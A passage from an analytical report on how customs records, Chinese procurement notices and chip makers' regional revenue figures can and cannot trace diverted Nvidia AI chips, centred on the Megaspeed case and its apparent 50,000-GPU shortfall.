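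Bin Ramli did not check the method against known cases either. A proper validation would use diversions that courts or companies have since documented, such as the servers that Gigabyte traced, and run the method on data from before anyone knew about them. It would then count how many of these cases the method flagged and how many harmless flows it also flagged. Even a good algorithm would probably miss most cases in totals as coarse as those for Malaysia, because a few hundred servers barely change a monthly sum.

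Simple changes to the categories may reveal more than a better algorithm. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) separated processors from memory chips in statistics on China's chip exports. Processor exports to Malaysia had stagnated while those to Vietnam had grown, and DGAP concluded that Vietnam was the more important transshipment hub. A single total for all chips would have hidden this finding. However, the data cover chips leaving China, so they do not show where smuggled Nvidia servers are.

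## Customs records of single shipments, and the Megaspeed case

For some countries, data firms sell the individual customs declarations behind the monthly totals. Each one covers a single shipment and names its sender and its receiver, called the consignee. The description of the goods matters most for tracing AI chips, because an H100 board and a PC motherboard share a tariff code but the words "NVIDIA H100" in the description distinguish them.

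Researchers have used these records to find restricted chips on their way to China and Russia, mostly in small numbers. The same kind of record suggests that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia GPUs than Nvidia's staff catalogued at its data centres.

### Who sells shipment records

Firms such as ImportGenius, NBD and Big Trade Data collect declarations and cargo lists from many countries, clean up the company names and sell access to the records. They get the data from customs offices, ports, carriers and brokers but seldom explain which source supplied which record, so a buyer cannot easily tell whether the data for a given month are complete.

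Laws on publishing shipment records differ by country. The United States makes the cargo lists of arriving ships public but not those of aircraft, and AI servers usually travel by air because they are expensive and lose value quickly. In 2022 India made it an offence to publish the customs details of an importer's or exporter's goods, yet vendors had detailed Indian records for 2024.

| Place | Are records with company names on sale? | What an analyst can see |
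|---|---|---|
| India, Vietnam | Yes, often with detailed descriptions | Arrivals and departures |
| Malaysia, Indonesia | Yes, from some vendors | Arrivals and some departures |
| Russia | Yes, from vendors and leaks | Mainly arrivals |
| United States | Only ships' cargo lists | Very little trade in AI servers |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong, mainland China | Generally not | Only what the other country's records contain |

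The places in the last row leave a serious gap. Most accelerators are first shipped from Taiwan, many sellers are in Singapore, and smuggled chips end up in Hong Kong or mainland China, so an analyst often sees only the middle of the route.

### Linking an import to a re-export

An analyst usually begins by searching the descriptions for product names, such as "A100" or "PowerEdge XE9680", a Dell server that holds eight accelerators. Each match gives the name of a consignee, and company registers, addresses and websites may show who owns that company. The analyst then checks whether the company sent shipments in later months, and compares the models and quantities it sent with those it had received.

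All Eyes on Wagner, a website of the investigative group INPACT, used this method to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, for two Chinese companies. Etron Vietnam sent eight A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and sixteen more in October. A trade association's listing linked the sender to the website of a Chinese company, ETRON Global. A press article described the receiver as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a Shanghai-listed manufacturer with a matching website. The sender and receiver therefore seem to belong to the same Chinese group.

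That link is fairly good, but it is based on company ownership rather than on identifying the machines, because shipment records rarely include serial numbers. The records also do not show whether anyone held a US licence, or whether the boards were going back to a manufacturer for repair.

INPACT's second trail has several gaps. In February and March 2025, a Malaysian logistics firm, United Despatch Agent, sent two air shipments to a company in Chengdu, described as "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". There is no GeForce H100, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming hardware. INPACT suspects deliberate disguise, but a clerical error is at least as likely, because someone hiding an H100 would be unlikely to write its name on the form. The "baseboard" description leaves the number of chips unclear, because Nvidia's A100 baseboards carry either four or eight.

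The logistics firm was probably a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other companies, so the real supplier is unknown. INPACT could not identify the buyer either and found only an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. INPACT suggests that the chips could have benefited a Huawei computing centre in the same district, but the shared location is very weak evidence for that.

Shell companies cause a similar problem, because one that buys a single batch of chips, resells it locally and closes never appears as an exporter. When chips go from Malaysia to Hong Kong through Singapore, the Singapore to Hong Kong leg leaves no record that an analyst can buy.

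Double counting, by contrast, inflates totals. One server may appear when it enters India and again when it leaves, in the files of two vendors, or under both the forwarder's name and the owner's.

### Shipments to China and Russia

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group in Washington that studies illicit trade, has published the largest search for such shipments to China. It identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $34,000 per chip, they would total about 400 chips.

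C4ADS describes all 50 shipments as diverted. Most of them probably were, because the United States denied licences for such exports by default, but a customs entry alone cannot prove diversion.

C4ADS had already worked with the New York Times on an investigation published in August 2024. Trade records showed that a Vietnamese company had imported servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS reported that the same company sent similar hardware to a consignee in Beijing. The records did not show that the hardware sent to Beijing came from the Taiwan shipment.

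Shipment records showed a much larger flow to Russia. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of data from ImportGenius and NBD. Between March and August 2024, India imported 1,407 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers from Malaysia. India exported 1,111 of these servers to Russia, and the report named a Mumbai pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, as the shipper. The specifications of 998 servers listed H100s.

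The 998 servers held almost 8,000 H100s, at eight chips per server, and were worth about $270 million at $34,000 per chip. That is twenty times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. The link between the imports and the exports is also stronger than usual, because shipping documents for at least 834 of the Russia-bound servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin. About 300 of the imported servers do not appear among the exports. They may have stayed in India, left later or left under another description.

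The servers were so easy to trace because the exporter had little reason to hide them. American and European rules forbid sending such servers to Russia, but India has not adopted those sanctions, so an exporter there could declare the goods truthfully. India's government said it had looked into the US allegations and acted on them.

### Chinese purchasing records

Public institutions in China publish tenders and contract awards, some of which name Nvidia products. These documents cover the end of the route, which shipment records usually miss.

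C4ADS reviewed contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The buyers were universities and research institutes in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen and Kunming. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from one such company.

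Earlier searches covered more documents of the same kind. For the New York Times investigation, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many notices named A100, H100, A800 or H800 chips and appeared on the Chinese military's official procurement channels. The three searches may have found some of the same purchases, so adding up their results could count those purchases more than once.

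These records are good evidence that Chinese institutions wanted restricted chips and that local dealers offered them, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. A tender is only a request. In one of C4ADS's examples, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. A purchase in 2025 also doesn't show when the chip entered China. Nvidia could sell the A100 there freely until October 2022, and it sold the A800 and H800 there lawfully until the rules of October 2023, so some of these chips may come from old stock. Records of H100s are stronger evidence of smuggling because selling that chip to China has required a licence since its launch.

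### Why the sums are so small

Smugglers moved $1 billion in AI chips between April and July 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites. The 50 shipments that C4ADS identified are worth little more than 1% of that. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". Its method misses some smuggled chips because a chip has to meet several conditions before an analyst can find it.

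A few ordinary gaps in customs records could cause an analyst to miss most smuggled chips. As an invented example, suppose half of all smuggled chips pass through a country whose records are on sale, one in ten of those consignments is described honestly, and vendors obtain records of half of the honest ones. An analyst would then see 2.5% of the total. The search of purchasing records was even narrower because it covered only public institutions over six and a half months. China's large technology companies, which need the most chips, do not publish tenders.

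Scaling up the number of shipments found would not give a reliable total, because they are not a random sample. They come from senders who named the product openly, and those senders may be smaller or less careful than the rest. A group that moves thousands of servers has more to lose if it is caught, so it has more reason to declare them as "computer parts".

### How Megaspeed grew

The Megaspeed investigation used shipment records for imports that were apparently lawful and openly declared. The question was whether the chips were still where the company said they were.

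Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that it was sold twice in 2023. Five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. That November, Huang's company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

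Megaspeed rents out computing power to customers including the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US controls did not cover such rentals until November 2026. From its founding to November 2025, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 GPUs. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. More than half the chips were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. An earlier New York Times investigation, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, traced nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products through ImportGenius records.

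Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, according to Crypto News Navigator. Since its purchases totalled $4.6 billion, it would have bought at least $2.3 billion of hardware in those weeks. Taiwan reported $2.74 billion of GPU exports to Malaysia in April 2025. If Megaspeed's hardware came mainly from Taiwan, the company may account for a large part of the peak in Malaysia's imports.

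Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and it was long unclear how it paid for the chips. Internal documents that Reuters described on 1 December 2026 show 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. In March 2025 Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, agreed to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for Blackwell systems, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Customers' advance payments could therefore have financed the imports.

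The $13.3 billion includes loans, deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure hardware alone. Two examples show how deals overlap. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". The subsidiary also ordered 249 GB300 modules, and a supplementary agreement with Apex adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity. That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, the 16-bit throughput of a GB300 rack with 72 chips. In both cases, Megaspeed probably bought machines and then rented the same ones to Alibaba's subsidiary.

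The equipment orders are more useful for checking the customs figures. The chip counts per unit below are inferred from the prices, which fit a 72-chip rack at about $3.2 million and an eight-chip server at about $245,000.

| Largest equipment orders | Price | Units | Chips per unit | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks | $804m | 249 | 72 | 17,900 |
| H100 servers | $843m | 3,450 | 8 | 27,600 |
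| H200 servers | $746m | 3,066 | 8 | 24,500 |
| H800 servers | $42m | 166 | 8 | 1,300 |
| Total | $2,435m | | | 71,400 |

The average price is about $34,100 per chip, compared with $33,800 in the customs records.

### Five explanations for 50,000 GPUs

Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the inspectors had catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 GPUs, 50,000 fewer than the customs records showed. At the average import price, the difference is worth $1.7 billion. The comparison is a simple form of material balance, an audit check of what a company received against what it has on hand.

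Some of the chips may have arrived after the inspections. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed later imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). That is close to the $804 million Megaspeed agreed to pay for the 249 GB300 racks in July, so these may be the same goods, which would make them about 17,500 chips. If the inspections came first and the customs total includes these imports, timing explains a third of the gap.

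Others may have been in storage. US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office that summarises the New York Times investigation. Megaspeed had a plausible reason to buy early, since it expected a licence rule in May 2025. It also lacked space. With the power figures used earlier for Malaysia, 50,000 chips need 83 to 116 megawatts, including cooling. Megaspeed's records list a seven-year agreement in May 2025 with the Malaysian company YTL for 96 megawatts, which is within that range. If a hall was not ready, the servers would have been left in a warehouse, where an inspector visiting data centres might not count them.

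Inspectors may also have missed entire sites. Megaspeed's records mention projects in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, in buildings belonging to several operators. The Thai projects can explain part of the gap only if the chips entered Malaysia or Indonesia first. Chips that went straight to Thailand would not be in the import total, so if Nvidia's staff counted them there, the real gap would be larger than 50,000.

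The customs data could be wrong. A clerk may have entered eight chips as eight servers, or two subsidiaries may have declared the same machines as they moved between countries. But for double counting to explain the whole discrepancy, 50,000 of the 86,000 catalogued chips would need to appear twice. The close match between the average prices also makes a widespread mix-up of chips and servers unlikely.

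Reuters' documents support the same conclusion. Apex's two large deposits cover 615 and 440 systems at about $3.45 million per system, and these are probably 72-chip racks as well. Both entries amend one agreement, so the 440 may replace the 615 or add to them. Together with the orders in the table, the records imply between 103,000 and 147,000 chips. Even the lower figure is above 86,000. However, these totals are for chips ordered, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

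Finally, someone may have sent the missing chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that such systems are too big to smuggle. In eight-chip servers, 50,000 GPUs would weigh about 800 tonnes, or roughly eight loads for a large cargo plane. That much would be hard to hide all at once, but less so if it were moved over many months. Epoch AI lists the gap among its evidence of large-scale diversion by cloud companies.

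The most direct physical evidence comes from loan filings in Shanghai. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) describes how two companies there listed a GB300 rack and a GB200 server as collateral. The machines were at a data-centre project with ties to Alice Huang. In 2024, Megaspeed had shown investors a picture of that project when presenting its largest data centre. One of the borrowers confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed.

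These facts are stronger evidence of links between the people and companies than of links between the machines. TechSpot writes that there is no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site. Gigabyte, which built the rack and traced it to a Malaysian customer, says it was a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached China is unconfirmed. Megaspeed placed its large GB300 order with a different company, Aivres Systems in California, which has ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. The rack holds 72 chips, about 0.1% of the number missing.

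Timing and storage together could explain the whole 2025 gap. Those explanations become less convincing with time, because few companies would leave $1.7 billion of fast-ageing hardware in boxes for eighteen months. A new count in late 2026 would be a much better test than the old inspections, especially if someone compared serial numbers with the sellers' invoices.

### Replies from Nvidia and Megaspeed

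Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that its inspections had accounted for all the chips. It also said that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The statement about the chips would be consistent with Bloomberg's figures if Nvidia checked the equipment against a list of what it expected to find rather than against the import records.

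The later imports do not necessarily contradict Nvidia's claim to have cut Megaspeed off, because server builders could have delivered machines from existing stock. By December 2026 Nvidia said it was completing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Nvidia also said it was cooperating with congressional investigations.

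Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full census could settle the question of the 50,000 chips if the firm visits warehouses as well as data centres and Megaspeed publishes the results or gives them to investigators.

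### The investigations in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and the police wanted to know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

Singapore's police had legal powers and their own customs files, but they ran into the same problem as private analysts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police could not rely on the declarations alone and needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. They asked for information about the American server builder Super Micro. The ministry says the company gave limited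 cooperation, and the US Justice Department and the FBI gave limited help despite repeated requests.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang committed an offence over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

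The US government confirmed its own investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang had made Megaspeed famous. He resigned over the reports, which Reuters could not verify, and returned 11 days later. In a statement dated 16 November (Department of Justice, 2026), the Commerce and Justice departments wrote that Commerce had "initiated an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 for potential export control violations". Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

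The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to act against Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The statement confirms that a criminal investigation exists, but not that anyone committed a crime. It gives no number of missing chips and mentions no shipment to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) recorded no public charges or court filings as of 1 December.

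House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked for a meeting. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults the department to answer questions and ask for guidance.

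On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will normally refuse these licences. It listed the companies because it saw a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. The listing required much less proof than a criminal conviction would. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

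Megaspeed could have broken the law even if every chip is still in Southeast Asia, because sales to a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the chips go. C4ADS describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, while Nvidia has said Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Reuters could not establish whether Megaspeed's suppliers had obtained any licences they needed. The Reuters documents do not show hardware reaching China or who used the computing power.

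## What chip companies' revenue by region does and does not show

If the GB300 racks that Megaspeed ordered from Aivres in California reached Malaysia, customs officers there would record an import. Nvidia would record only its sale of parts to Aivres, most likely under "United States".

Chip companies' accounts are useful because they cover every chip sold, including those that a smuggler later relabels as "computer parts". The breakdown by region is harder to interpret. Accounting rules require it so that investors can judge how much a company depends on countries where a war, tariff or export ban might cut off sales. Under both the American rules and the international ones that Taiwan follows, companies must report revenue from the home country, from all foreign countries together, and from any single foreign country where it is material. They must explain how they assign sales to countries,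 but they can choose the method.

Chip companies commonly assign a sale to a region by billing address, shipping address or the location of the buyer's headquarters. Suppose an American cloud company orders accelerators through its Singapore subsidiary, and Nvidia ships them to a Taiwanese factory, which builds them into servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The sale would be counted under Singapore by billing address, Taiwan by shipping address and the United States by headquarters. None of these methods would assign it to Malaysia, where the chips end up.

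### The $23.7 billion billed to Singapore

Until 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to regions by what its annual report for fiscal 2025 (the year to 26 January 2025) called "the billing location of the customer". Singapore was its second-largest market by this measure that year, with $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue. The figure attracted suspicion in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model and people asked where it had obtained its chips.

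Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of total revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the goods billed there went to other places. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore were less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

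These figures make Singapore an unlikely destination for most of the chips, but they do not show where the chips went. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore in the quarter to July 2025 was for customers based in the United States. This does not show where the chips are either, since an American company can put them in a data centre anywhere.

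In the quarter to October 2025 Nvidia switched to the location of its customers' headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to its annual report for fiscal 2026, describes this as "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". The company recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for the same sales:

| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing address | By headquarters | Difference |
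|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | part of "other" | |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | |

Nvidia's accounts no longer list Singapore separately. Even if every customer in the new "other" category were Singaporean, they would account for only $4.4 billion of revenue. That means at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore came from companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China. The new figures support Nvidia's explanation that Singapore was mainly a billing centre, but the change also removed the only line in the accounts that would have shown a sudden rise in Singaporean invoices.

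### Chinese companies with bills outside China

The increase for China is better evidence of who buys the chips than Singapore's disappearance from the regional figures, though it has received less attention. When revenue from companies headquartered in China exceeds revenue billed to addresses in China, Chinese companies must have been billed elsewhere for at least the difference. The actual amount could be larger, because foreign companies with Chinese billing addresses reduce the difference.

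Nvidia's original reports for three periods give the billing figures, and its later ones give the recalculated figures:

| China, including Hong Kong, $ billion | By billing address | By headquarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The difference quadrupled in a year and then reached half of the new annual amount in a single quarter. This fits the growth of Chinese companies' data centres in Southeast Asia, for which they would buy hardware through foreign subsidiaries, but it is only weak evidence of that growth because the figures cover all of Nvidia's products and direct customers. For example, Lenovo, headquartered in Hong Kong, builds servers for customers around the world. If Nvidia counts Lenovo as Chinese, the Nvidia products in a Lenovo server at a German university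 add to the difference.

News reports still describe the later figures as sales to China. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, repeats that Nvidia recorded nearly $20 billion of sales to China in the previous year. That matches the $19.7 billion in Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026, which is revenue from companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong. Some of the goods those companies bought probably never entered either place.

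### The $4.55 billion in the quarter to April 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $4.55 billion from customers headquartered in China for the three months to 26 April 2026. In the same report, it said it had shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China that quarter. Hopper includes the H100, H200 and H20, so none of this revenue came from sales under the new H200 licences.

These statements are compatible because one is about where goods went and the other is about who bought them. A comparison with the previous year suggests that the $4.55 billion was part of a lasting business. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia earned $9.66 billion from Chinese customers and shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper products to China. If Chinese companies bought all of those products, they spent about $5.1 billion on everything else from Nvidia. The $4.55 billion they spent a year later was only 10% less.

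Nvidia does not say what they bought, and several explanations remain possible.

Graphics cards for games and PCs account for some of it, since Nvidia can sell many of them in China, but probably not all of it. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars was $6.4 billion in that quarter, so Chinese companies would have had to buy 71% of these products to account for all of it. Such a high share is implausible because Taiwan has several large makers of graphics cards.

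Some of the Chinese revenue may also have come from networking equipment for data centres, such as switches and cables. Nvidia's worldwide sales of this equipment were $31.4 billion in fiscal 2026. The company used to report them separately from sales of computing products, but its new revenue table divides data-centre sales by type of customer instead, so it does not show how much of the Chinese revenue came from networking.

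The rest could be accelerators for use outside China. Nvidia's statement covers only Hopper products shipped to China, so it does not rule out sales of Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop such exports. According to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, the department had created a possible loophole about a year earlier, and nobody knew how many chips companies had exported through it. The quarter to April 2026 falls within that year. Revenue from accelerators for use outside China would also include sales to Chinese server builders that supply foreign customers.

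Smuggling is a poor explanation for the revenue Nvidia reports from China. A smuggler who buys through a Malaysian reseller wants Nvidia to see a Malaysian customer, or no customer beyond the server builder. Nvidia is therefore more likely to count diverted chips under the United States, Taiwan or "other" than under China. For the same reason, a fall in its Chinese revenue would not show that fewer chips were reaching China.

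### The quarter to October 2026

In November, Nvidia announced total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. It normally publishes the regional breakdown in its full quarterly report, which was expected in early December. On 4 December the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could not file the report on time.

The reasons for the delay affect how far outsiders can rely on Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia found serious weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), which summarises the company's notice. The weaknesses included managers' failure to disclose relationships that they were required to report. For its fiscal 2026 annual report and the two quarterly reports that followed, Nvidia withdrew its conclusion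 that these controls worked. It is also re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and whether they affect its accounts.

The withdrawn conclusions concern the controls, not the revenue, so the regional figures for those periods still stand. But the review covers Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's products change hands, and it could lead the company to describe some customers differently. The SEC has also begun an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, and its exact subject is not public.

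For the October quarter, Nvidia has so far broken down its revenue by type of customer. Of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, meaning the large public clouds and consumer internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Revenue from this second group is growing faster, by 195% in a year according to secwatch.observer. The group includes small cloud companies like Megaspeed, and it is much harder to track than a handful of giant clouds.

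### Server makers between Nvidia and the user

In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue. The smallest of the three spent about $13 billion, more than all Taiwanese customers together ($12.0 billion), so all three must have their headquarters in the United States. Nvidia does not name them. They could be cloud companies that buy for themselves or server builders, such as Dell, that sell worldwide.

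For Taiwan, Nvidia gives rare information about where its end customers are based. Taiwanese customers spent $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data-centre purchases were for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% comes to at most $10.2 billion, and less if some of the Taiwanese revenue was for gaming products. At $34,000 to $50,000 per chip, that maximum would be 200,000 to 300,000 accelerators for end customers in Asia, the Middle East and elsewhere.

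This range is useful for anyone looking for chips diverted through Taiwanese server makers, but the amount diverted could be higher. The 76% is Nvidia's own estimate, and an end customer "based in" the United States may have its data centre in Malaysia or a parent company in China.

### Chinese-owned companies in California

A customer's headquarters can be in a different country from its owners. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres. The US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes.

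According to Faisal, Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, as domestic American sales. RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The lease is worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip at eight chips per server, which is roughly what the chips cost to buy.

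According to trade records that the New York Times analysed, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's revenue from all customers outside the United States, Taiwan and China was only $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so someone who relied on the regional table would conclude that Southeast Asia bought hardly any accelerators. Aivres used to be called Inspur, like the Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in March 2023, but Aivres itself is not on the list. Faisal calls Inspur the parent of Aivres, while PC Gamer describes a looser link through a holding company that is one-third Chinese-owned.

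Revenue by headquarters and import statistics can assign the same chips to different countries. Aivres bought about 2,300 chips from Nvidia for 32 GB200 racks and sold the racks to an Indonesian telecoms company. A Wall Street Journal investigation placed the racks in a data centre in Jakarta, which a Chinese AI company used from abroad. PC Gamer's retelling describes the racks as ending up with the Chinese company. The chips would count as American in revenue by headquarters and as Indonesian in import statistics, although their user was Chinese.

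Export controls depend on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so RiCloud could count as American in Nvidia's revenue table and Chinese under the licensing rules. Nvidia does not explain in the table how it classifies a subsidiary whose parent is in another country. If it sometimes uses the parent's location, purchases by companies like Aivres could be part of the $4.55 billion.

The same question applies to companies in Southeast Asia. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) found that the Chinese government partly owns one of Nvidia's partners there. If that company buys directly from Nvidia, its purchases would normally be counted under "other". Kress's statement about Singapore has the same limitation, since a customer "based in the United States" could be a company like RiCloud.

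### AMD, TSMC and the Taiwanese server makers

Nvidia's disclosures are fairly detailed by the standards of the industry. The other main companies in the supply chain use different methods, which makes it risky to compare their figures for the same country:

| Company | How it assigns revenue to a country | Main difficulty for tracing AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Headquarters of the direct customer | The direct customer is often a server maker |
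| AMD | Customer's billing address | AI accelerators are a minority of its sales |
| TSMC | Mainly the customer's headquarters | Its customers design chips and rarely use them |
| Taiwanese server makers | Usually the customer's location | Their monthly figures are mostly company totals |

AMD, Nvidia's closest American competitor, still reports revenue by billing address. China and Hong Kong accounted for $6.2 billion of its revenue in 2024, or 24%. Most of this probably didn't come from AI accelerators, because AMD earned only a little over $5 billion from them worldwide and also sells processors for PCs, game consoles and ordinary servers. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, AMD reported about $390 million of sales to China of the MI308, an accelerator designed to comply with US controls. This figure is more useful for tracking chips than AMD's revenue by region because it covers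 one product and one destination.

TSMC attributed 70% of its 2024 revenue to North America and 11% to China. A wafer made for Nvidia counts as North American even if the finished chip never leaves Asia. The Chinese share covers phone, car and other chips that Chinese companies design, so it does not measure imports of Nvidia hardware. TSMC's figures are more useful for estimating total output. The company told investors that AI accelerators made up close to a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $13 billion. That includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, many of which never appear in sales figures because the designer keeps them.

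Taiwanese server makers report their revenue soonest. Listed companies in Taiwan, including Foxconn's parent Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron and Gigabyte, must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. A jump in their sales can indicate a large increase in server deliveries long before Nvidia files its accounts. Their financial statements, which come later, break revenue down by region and generally identify large customers only by letter.

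A server maker's revenue also depends on who pays for the chips. If the server maker buys accelerators from Nvidia and resells them in finished servers, its revenue includes their full price. If the customer supplies the accelerators, the server maker may record little more than its assembly fee. Two companies that build the same number of servers can therefore report very different sales. Adding a server maker's revenue to Nvidia's would count many of the same chips twice.

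### A limit on output and a check on customs data

Total revenue is more useful than the regional split, because Nvidia cannot have sold more chips than its revenue would pay for:

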